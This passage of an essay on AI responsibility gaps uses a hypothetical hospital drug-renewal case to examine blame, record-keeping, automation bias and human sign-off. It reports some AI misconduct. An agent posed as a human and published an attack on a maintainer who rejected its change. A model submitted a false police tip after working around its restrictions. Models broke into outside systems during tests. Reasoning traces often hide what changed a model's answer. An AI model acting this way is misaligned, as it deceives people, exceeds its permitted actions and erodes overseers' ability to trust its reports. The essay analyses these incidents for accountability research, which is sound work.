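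Some philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the blameless driver is morally answerable at all. Others might object that Kiener has changed the subject, since the worry was that nobody is to blame. He replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but this isn't a gap because nobody needs to be. He doubts that people who have a fair way of making one another answer also need blame, except where the answers reveal a fault.

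Kiener says that an answer need not be a detailed explanation, so an engineer could meet his requirement by truthfully saying that she had done her best and the failure was beyond her control. The woman would still not know why the software had renewed her drug.

### Taking responsibility by saying so

The hospital would not have to single anyone out if somebody volunteered to take responsibility. In an earlier article, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) asked whether people can make themselves responsible simply by declaring it, much as they can give permission by consenting.

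In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggested in reply to Sparrow that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. As Kiener describes this view, a military commander must accept in advance that she is liable to blame and punishment for any harm her weapons cause. Kiener rejects this view. He thinks she can make herself answerable, even after the harm has occurred.

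Suppose the hospital's medical director announces that she will answer for every overnight renewal, without taking on blame for them. This gives the woman someone to question, though the director may turn out to have done nothing wrong. If the director took on blame as well, people could punish her for a flaw she had no way of finding, which is the unfairness that worried Sparrow.

Critics object that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener suggests in a later article that if the director was already one of many answerable people, her announcement only makes it fair for others to go to her first. This works only for people who had some part in the harm, so an outsider hired to apologise for the hospital's software would be a spokesman and would not take on responsibility.

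### Gaps that may not need closing

Other philosophers accept that gaps exist but think some are harmless or even welcome. Danaher himself defended some gaps in 2022. An intensive care doctor with one free bed and two dying patients has no good option, and she may be troubled by the choice for years. Letting a machine make such tragic choices would spare her that burden. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argued in 2023 that being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person even if it causes no distress. That would be a reason to automate even choices that are not tragic.

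Renewing the woman's prescription was not a tragic choice, because stopping the tablets would have wronged nobody. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring's argument applies better, because a doctor working alone might have ignored the kidney result and been responsible for a serious wrong. But their argument is about the interests of the person deciding, and the woman is hurt just as badly either way.

Gogoshin doubts the value of blame itself, arguing that blame and punishment have well-documented harms and that people can encourage responsible behaviour in other ways. One example is the confidential reporting scheme for American pilots. Gogoshin accepts that there are responsibility gaps where AI is used, but not that AI causes them.

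Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can routinely escape blame will take less care. The research on malpractice only weakly supports this worry, although the doctors in those studies could still face blame from patients and colleagues.

### Who could have prevented the outcome

Some researchers have formalized the idea that a person is responsible only if she could have acted otherwise, which lets them prove theorems about it. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

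Suppose two doctors, Asha and Tom, review the woman's renewal alongside the software. The three vote without seeing each other's votes, and the majority decides. All three vote to renew. If Asha had voted against, Tom and the software would have outvoted her, so she could not have prevented the renewal. The same is true of Tom, and of the software even if we count it as an agent, so nobody is responsible for the renewal.

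A closer vote makes no difference. If the software had voted against the renewal, Asha could have stopped it by also voting against. But she still had no vote that would have stopped it regardless of how the other two voted.

Changing the rule can move the gap without closing it.

| Rule | Responsible if the drug is wrongly renewed | Responsible if the drug is wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of Asha, Tom and the software | Nobody | Nobody |
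| Either doctor can stop the drug | Asha and Tom | Nobody |
| Asha decides after hearing the others | Asha | Asha |

If either doctor can stop the drug, each could have prevented the harmful renewal. But neither can guarantee that a patient who needs the drug will get it, because the other might object.

Naumov and Tao prove a general result for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what happened at earlier steps. A process avoids gaps for both outcomes exactly when, however it unfolds, there is some point at which one person can settle the matter either way. They call this an "elected dictatorship". The person need not use the power. A dean who could decide a question but refers it to a committee is responsible for whatever the committee decides. By this reasoning, a medical director who can take over any renewal is responsible for all of them. She could never find time for ten million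 renewals, but the definition does not take that into account.

Voting in turn can shrink a responsibility gap. Suppose the software votes first, then Asha, then Tom, and each can see the earlier votes. If the software and Asha both vote to renew, the matter is settled and nobody is responsible for the decision. But Asha could have voted against renewal and left the decision to Tom, who would then have been responsible. Asha is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov (2025) call second-order responsibility in *Higher-Order Responsibility*.

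Requiring a guarantee can lead to strange conclusions. In many US states, a prisoner on death row can get clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Most people would blame the board if it turned down an innocent prisoner, but *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) notes that the board is not responsible for his death under this definition, because the governor might have refused anyway.

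*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) sets a weaker condition, under which people are responsible if they helped to cause an outcome and had an alternative that would have made them less likely to contribute to it. Asha and Tom are then both responsible for the unanimous renewal, since either could have voted against it. The gap in this example therefore comes from requiring a guarantee, and does not depend on one of the voters being software.

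Braham and van Hees also prove that if everyone who is responsible must be responsible for the same features of the outcome, avoiding gaps in responsibility requires a single decider. Without that condition, a group with several deciders can avoid gaps too. Suppose a hiring committee appoints a man who is a theorist. Depending on how the members voted, one may be responsible for the appointee being a theorist and another for his being a man. Braham and van Hees would accept this fragmentation of responsibility because they think gaps and single deciders are both worse.

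### The premise in dispute

Most of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts of the woman's case. The two sides divide most clearly over whether being responsible for a harm requires control over the particular decision that caused it. Matthias thinks it does, as does Sparrow for machines that really choose. People who blame the managers for an unreasonable risk think that control over the risk is enough. Kiener requires only that a person contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it. Danaher argued in 2022 that not every gap is bad, and that argument doesn't depend on whether responsibility requires such control.

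*Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) traces the dispute to an older one about what responsibility is. Philosophers once commonly assumed that facts about a person, such as whether she could have acted otherwise, settle whether she is responsible, and that others should hold her responsible only if she is. In 1962 P. F. Strawson reversed this order, arguing that our practice of holding one another responsible, through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, makes people responsible.

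If responsibility depends on facts about control and knowledge, those facts may be missing, which may leave a responsibility gap. Some philosophers who take this approach deny the gap because they think someone has enough control. If responsibility depends on our practices, the question is whether the woman's resentment towards the managers would be fitting. Oimann and Tollon found no author who starts from practices and still believes in the gap.

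Starting from practices also has a problem, since small children would not become morally responsible if most people began to hold them responsible. Strawson's followers usually answer that resentment has to be fitting as well as common. But to decide whether the woman's resentment is fitting, we would probably ask what the managers knew about the software and what they could have done about it. Matthias started from these same facts about knowledge and control.

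## Why it is hard to trace an AI decision to someone answerable

Even if everyone agreed that somebody at the hospital or the developer was to blame for the woman's collapse, she would still have to find out who it was and obtain evidence against them. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do. Researchers still use her list for AI, according to *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026).

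One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing some of them. Programmers had made errors in its code, engineers had left out safety locks that older machines had, and managers had dismissed early warnings from hospitals. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that each can blame the others.

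Another barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable. All large programs contain some, so people come to see the resulting harm as bad luck. But a bug that ordinary testing would have found is still somebody's failure, even if other bugs would have remained.

People also blame the computer itself because it often did contribute to the harm, but this ends the inquiry before anyone asks who built or bought it. In other cases, they blame the nearest human operator. Software companies often claim ownership of their programs while using licence terms to disclaim liability for the harm those programs cause.

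Dan Davies' 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine* adds the idea of an accountability sink, an arrangement that keeps blame from reaching anyone who could change anything. A passenger whose flight is cancelled may shout at an airline employee who has no power over the policy, while the managers who wrote it never hear the complaint. The hospital's renewal service would be a sink if the woman's only option were to phone a clerk who could tell her only that the software had approved her tablets.

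### Reconstructing one renewal

Suppose the hospital wants to explain what happened. The developer built the renewal software on a language model rented from a larger company. Each night the software fetches patients' records, uses a separate program to check for dangerous drug combinations, and gives every renewal a risk score from 0 to 100. It renews prescriptions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a doctor. An investigator would need six records.

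| Record | Who probably holds it | What the investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model company and developer | Whether today's software is the software that made the decision |
| Prompt (the instructions and data the model received) | Developer | Whether the instructions mentioned kidney function |
| Retrieved data | Developer, with the originals at the hospital | Whether the software received the kidney result |
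| Tool calls (requests to other programs) | Developer and the owners of those programs | Whether the drug checker failed |
| Threshold | Hospital or developer, depending on who sets it | Whether the model misjudged the risk or a person chose to accept it |
| Human edits | Hospital | Whether someone overrode a warning |

The investigator would start with the model version, because the model company may have updated the model since that night. If the old version is no longer available, nobody can run the woman's case through it again. The investigator would then check the prompt, which the developer may rewrite every few weeks. An engineer who shortened it in June could have removed a line about kidney function.

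Only a timestamped copy of the data the software retrieved can show whether it had the woman's kidney result when it renewed the drug. The result is in her record now, but the laboratory may have filed it an hour after the software retrieved her data. If the software never received the result, the investigator should question the people who connected it to the laboratory's system. If the software had the result and renewed the drug anyway, the model or its instructions are more likely to be at fault.

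The record of tool calls might show that the drug checker never returned a result and that the software treated the missing result as an all-clear. The engineer who wrote that rule would then need to explain it.

Investigators may need to question whoever set the threshold. Suppose the woman's renewal scored 18, and the hospital had raised the threshold from 15 to 20 in the spring because doctors were receiving too many cases. Under the old threshold, a doctor would have seen her case. An investigator who examined only the model would not find the person who raised it. Similarly, the record of human edits could lead to a pharmacist who dismissed a warning before dispensing the tablets.

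Keeping these records would not take much space. If each renewal generated 100 kilobytes, 10 million renewals would fill about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Privacy is a better reason to delete the records, since they contain patients' medical details. Often, though, the hospital may not have thought to ask for them when it signed the contract.

### Why the hospital may lack the evidence

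The woman will probably complain to the hospital, because it is the only organisation she has dealt with, but the developer or the model company holds much of the information the hospital needs to answer her. Suppose the developer deletes its logs after 30 days. She collapsed ten days after the renewal, so if she needs another month to recover before she can complain, the logs will be gone. A court can order a company to disclose only the records it still has.

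The companies that hold the evidence may also have reasons to withhold it. Nguyen and colleagues describe how commercial secrecy makes AI systems harder to understand from outside. One computer science professor told them that how a company uses AI "would almost be a trade secret". A developer might refuse to show a hospital its prompts in case a competitor copied them. It may also worry that the prompts would prove it was at fault, and that worry gives a careless developer a reason to keep poor records.

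### Asking the model why

If the hospital asks the software to explain a decision, the explanation may leave out what actually determined it. Language models readily generate explanations, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, but both are further outputs of the model and may have the same omissions.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In most cases, then, a reader would not have learned from the reasoning what had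 changed the answer. These models date from early 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Written reasoning may also be more informative on hard problems that a model can't solve without working through the steps.

People give unreliable explanations too. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. The doctor who renewed a prescription because her clinic was full might sincerely believe she did so because the patient's blood pressure was steady.

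However, the hospital could run the woman's case through the software 100 times with the kidney result and 100 times without it, which it couldn't do with a doctor. If the software renewed the drug equally often both ways, the kidney result probably had little influence on the decision, even if the software's explanation discussed it at length. This test provides much better evidence than the explanation, but the hospital needs the original model version, prompt and data to run it.

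### How practitioners describe the problem

*No One to Blame* explores why accountability fails, using 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals. Thirteen had technical jobs such as AI engineer, seven worked in law, and seven studied or managed AI's effects on society and organisations. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the obstacles they found into nine categories in three groups.

- Structural obstacles are that too many people and organisations are involved, that the law cannot punish an AI system, and that rules are unclear or unknown to those who should follow them.
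- Technological obstacles are that people can't see how a system reached its output, that it has no moral understanding, and that it works or changes too fast for anyone to supervise.
- Normative obstacles, which concern people's attitudes and incentives, are that people shift blame, that they portray AI as beyond human control, and that companies put profit first.

The interviews show how easily people can shift blame along a supply chain. A machine-learning engineer compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure, and imagined a developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component." Another engineer said that in ordinary software you can find the faulty line of code, but with AI it is "difficult to point the finger at someone". A researcher who studies auditing thought that start-ups take less care because they expect regulators and customers to watch larger companies.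 Companies also shift blame through disclaimers and terms of service, and one interviewee called hiding behind AI "accountability washing".

The practitioners worried about different things from the academics. Twenty passages in the interviews concerned people who build or run AI without knowing the professional standards that apply to them, a problem absent from the 15 papers. Companies that portray AI as inevitable or uncontrollable came up in 27 passages in the papers and four in the interviews. These counts measure how often people discussed each problem, which may differ from how common it is. Nguyen and colleagues conducted the interviews for a broader project, so they did not ask about every obstacle. They also warn that the findings may not apply to healthcare.

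Nguyen and colleagues go further than Nissenbaum by arguing that some obstacles make accountability impossible. This is convincing if it means holding the AI system itself accountable, since the system can't experience punishment or remorse and better record-keeping won't change that. But it doesn't follow that nobody can answer for the woman's renewal. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the law could make people liable regardless of fault, and they think new rules or different incentives would overcome most of the obstacles.

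### Agents that delegate to other agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, often by using other software. Agents increasingly pass parts of their work to other agents, which makes decisions harder to reconstruct. The research review *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) explains that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so errors can spread and grow before anyone notices them.

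Suppose the renewal agent delegates the summary of the woman's record to a second agent, which delegates the summary of her blood tests to a third. The third agent compares her latest potassium reading with an old one and describes it as stable. The second leaves out the kidney result to keep its summary short. The renewal agent then approves the drug based on that reassuring summary. The decision would look sensible in the renewal agent's own log, because the mistakes happened in the two earlier steps, perhaps in software from another company.

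The number of records also grows quickly. If the renewal agent divides its work among three agents, and each of those divides its share among three more, 13 agents contribute to one renewal. Even if each agent's record independently has a 95% chance of surviving, the chance that all 13 survive is 0.95¹³, or about 51%.

It is sometimes hard to find out who started an AI agent. Nguyen and colleagues describe an incident involving OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. An agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had been posing as a human coding specialist on several websites, and its operator remained unidentified for more than a week.

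Nguyen and colleagues applied a 20-question checklist to OpenClaw and found 17 of the 20 problems the checklist covers. They acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, so a typical hospital product might do better. The most serious problem in the matplotlib case also had a fairly ordinary remedy. If the operator had been required to register the agent under a real name, the maintainer would have known whom to ask for an explanation.

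### A false tip to the police

A company can take months to discover what its own AI system has done, even when no other organisation is involved in running it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that this happened to Anthropic. The company had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website.

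Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and said it had seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. At least part of the explanation therefore lies with the people who wrote and approved the instructions.

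Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police looked for the message only after that, and found that it had been marked as spam and had never reached a detective. They did not explain why. If a detective had received it, investigators might have wasted time on it or even suspected an innocent person, and they would have had little reason to guess that an AI company was involved.

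On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and other incidents and says that those identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". The company withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It also briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

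The police named themselves and gave their own account, calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributed most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

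Anthropic answered for the tip as a company. It explained its conduct, the police judged it, and the company suffered bad publicity, so the episode broadly meets Bovens's definition of accountability. But the police learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them, and they had no say in when. The case was easy in one respect, because Anthropic had both built the model and used it. In the woman's case, the hospital, the developer and the model company would each have to find its own part of the evidence and be willing to share it.

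### Logs, incident reports and named owners

Logs are useful only if somebody searches them well. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI. In those transcripts they found a fourth incident, from January.

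Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. No team of people could have read so many transcripts, so this kind of search may be necessary. But Claude may share blind spots with the models it is checking. An outside reviewer could usefully repeat the search with a different company's model, and preparing records for outsiders had already helped once.

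Incident reports have a different weakness, because somebody must first recognise an incident. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' own reporting systems had received staff reports of only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often had not realised that they should report the event. AI could make this worse, because the woman's doctors might attribute her collapse to her failing kidneys and never consider the software. Hospitals could look for such cases by checking which patients became seriously ill soon after an automatic renewal.

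Punishment alone may not produce better reports. Nguyen and colleagues cite their earlier research suggesting that heavy sanctions can discourage developers from taking accountability seriously before anything goes wrong, while rewards encourage it. The confidential reporting scheme for American pilots already works partly on this principle.

A hospital could also name one person as the owner of its renewal software. Nguyen and colleagues think an organisation can solve its problem of many hands by allocating responsibility clearly and tracking who did what. They did not test this, but Lerner and Tetlock's review offers some indirect support and suggests that a hospital should name the owner before it buys the software.

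Naming someone as responsible for a system achieves little if she has no power over it. Nguyen and colleagues found several accounts of people who were formally responsible for systems they could not control. The person the hospital names as the software's owner would need the authority to switch it off and to approve any change to the threshold. She would also need a contract requiring the developer to keep its logs for as long as patients can bring claims, and to hand them over on request.

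## When a person signs off on an AI recommendation

Hospitals and ministries often promise that a person makes the final decision in each case, and few rely only on an owner who answers for a whole AI service. A doctor's sign-off on a renewal protects patients only if she can tell when the software is wrong, even if her name, licence and power to refuse seem to settle who is responsible. In experiments, people often follow wrong advice that they could have rejected.

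### What a sign-off requires

A doctor's approval of a renewal is a real check on the software only if she has five things.

- She needs time to look at the case as well as the recommendation.
- She needs the information that would reveal a mistake. A summary that leaves out the kidney result is no help, however carefully she reads it.
- She needs the competence to make the decision without the software, which she may gradually lose if she seldom does so.
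- She needs the authority to refuse, so that her refusal stops the renewal without a manager's agreement.
- She must not be penalised for refusing.

Hospitals can easily break the last condition without meaning to. Suppose approving a renewal takes one click, but refusing one requires a two-minute written explanation. A doctor who has only 90 seconds for each renewal falls behind every time she disagrees, so she can finish on time only by approving them all, even though nobody has told her to.

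### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how strongly it affects radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each in a standard category by how suspicious it looked. They believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

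| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misrated most of the scans that came with wrong suggestions. Every scan came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have rated the same scans without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice and did not test a real product. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, though radiologists might be less prepared for rarer mistakes.

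Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's finding. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. With so few readers, this is only weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias.

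Teaching people about AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

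That average includes the three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the other three was probably about twice as large. Doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that the course was not enough, but it can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

Doctors treating real patients may be more careful than doctors in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics. Researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments by trying to tell from the doctors' notes whether the chatbot had been involved, and they did barely better than chance. This suggests that doctors copied little, but the researchers did not plant errors to see whether doctors would notice them.

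*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed, so giving the doctor more time may not help. People also follow wrong advice when they have only one task to do, possibly because the advice is hard to verify. If so, putting the latest kidney and potassium results beside each recommendation might help the doctor more than an extra minute would.

### Better than the doctor, but worse than the software

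People who follow some wrong advice could still do better with AI than without it, and could even outperform the AI if they corrected enough of its mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and found that, on average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them brought gains when the people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better.

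Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By October 2026 they had included 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized improvement. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

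A hospital that compares its doctors with and without software may therefore see a clear improvement and never learn that the software would have done better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons allow a test against the software alone, and the tasks ranged well beyond medicine. The researchers also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work by hand.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors gained little from access to the model, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

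Later trials found larger benefits for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

### When review reduces errors

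Whether a reviewer reduces errors depends on three numbers. Let e be the proportion of the software's recommendations that are wrong, c the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects a wrong one, and f the chance that she wrongly overrides a correct one. The proportion of wrong decisions after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Without review it is simply e. Review therefore reduces errors only if

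e × c > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the errors the doctor removes, and the right side is the errors she adds. The table shows what happens to 10,000 renewals if she catches 60% of the software's errors.

| Software's error rate | Correct answers wrongly overridden | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 490 |
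| 1% | 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 100 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

A doctor whose review halves the errors of poor software can, with the same skill, add errors when she reviews good software, because there are few mistakes for her to catch and thousands of correct answers she might wrongly change. To remain useful as the software improves, she has to override it less often, which makes it hard for her managers to tell whether she is checking carefully or has stopped looking.

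*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides real numbers for the formula. In the study, 46 doctors in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI tool's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 answers, and only one doctor did worse with the tool.

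The study's counts imply that the tool alone was right 87.5% of the time. The doctors reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the tool was wrong, but they reached the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. If a hospital had used these doctors to review the tool, errors would have risen from 92 to 128. If the doctors had corrected and introduced errors at the same rates, review would have reduced errors only if the tool had been wrong more than about 24% of the time.

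These doctors were answering questions themselves, and they might have overridden the tool less often if their job had been to review its answers. But the tool ran on a fairly modest open model. GPT-5, the strongest model that Chanda and colleagues tested, answered about 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly, so a reviewer would have even less to correct.

Counting errors treats them as equally harmful, which they seldom are. Suppose that, in the second row of the table, all of the software's errors are dangerous renewals and all of the doctor's are needless refusals. She prevents 60 dangerous renewals but adds 99 needless refusals. If a refusal only means a phone call and another blood test, most patients would want her to review the software's recommendations. For a drug that prevents strokes, a needless refusal could do as much harm as a dangerous renewal. A hospital should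 therefore multiply each side of the inequality by how much harm that kind of error does.

Review also has to prevent enough harm to justify its cost. In the earlier cost example, adding a doctor's sign-off raised the cost of a renewal by $4, while the expected compensation for serious harm was only $3. Even a doctor who caught every dangerous renewal would cost more than the harm she prevented. If she caught 60%, her review would cover its cost only if the software seriously harmed more than about one patient in 45,000. These figures value an injury at what a court might award, but a hospital could reasonably value it more highly.

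### Reviewing fewer cases more carefully

Hospitals can make review more effective by giving the doctor only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software makes 100 errors in 10,000 renewals and flags 500 renewals as uncertain, including 50 of the errors. If the doctor reviews only those 500, again catching 60% of errors and wrongly overriding 1% of correct answers, she removes 30 errors and adds about 5. That leaves about 75 errors, compared with 139 when she reviewed everything. Even at six minutes per flagged case, she would finish in 50 hours, compared with 250 hours for reviewing every renewal at 90 seconds each.

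The Swedish breast screening trial worked in much this way, with software deciding which scans needed a second radiologist. *AutoAnalysis* also found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Those studies may have differed in other ways, so the idea is promising but not yet established. The obvious weakness of selective review is that nobody looks at the 50 errors the software failed to flag. The hospital would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged renewals.

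How the software presents its advice also matters. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether the tool's sources supported its answer. When the tool was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported the tool. Apparent support also made doctors who had been wrong more than twice as likely to adopt a correct answer, so removing the sources would mean fewer of these mistakes were corrected.

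Other research on explanations is mixed. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists relied on a model more appropriately when it showed its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, warns that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

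A hospital can test which design works for its own doctors. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags to see whether staff notice them. A hospital could similarly mix fictitious renewals, some dangerous and some safe, in with the real ones, then count how many of the dangerous ones its doctors catch and how many of the safe ones they refuse. This would give it direct estimates of c and f.

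Doctors can also notice problems that affect many patients at once, which case-by-case arithmetic leaves out. If a laboratory changes its units and ten patients in one morning appear to have impossible potassium levels, a doctor may phone the laboratory and stop the whole service, which could prevent hundreds of errors. But an automatic alarm might do the same, and a doctor who sees only a few renewals a day might miss the pattern.

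### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who adds little safety may still take most of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The presidential commission recommended better control rooms, yet its report stated that the accident would have been minor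 "except for human failures".

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how such blame can lead to a criminal conviction. Rafaela Vasquez was alone behind the wheel of the Uber test car that hit Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. Uber's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against Vasquez were possible.

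Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but had never correctly predicted her path. They also found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and named her distraction as the probable cause. They criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them alert. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

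Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is a less sympathetic example than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she had a working brake and nobody made her look at her phone. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Research on pilots had shown long before that people pay less attention as automation does more of the work, and that they struggle to take over in an emergency. Elish notes that Google's self-driving car programme, which later became Waymo, had changed direction after concluding that it could not reasonably solve this problem. Uber can be to blame for depending on Vasquez's attention even if she is also to blame for looking away.

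Operators don't always take the blame. The technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiation machines largely escaped it because they had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer by the time the press reported them. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, and are also more likely when the operator seems to have had a chance to step in. Her evidence comes mainly from press coverage and official reports of a few well-known American and French cases, so it shows how crumple zones form but not how common they are.

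The doctor who signed off on the woman's renewal seems to be in much the same position as Vasquez. The doctor's name is on the prescription, but finding out who set her workload or designed her screen would take a longer investigation.

### Lawyers who could have checked

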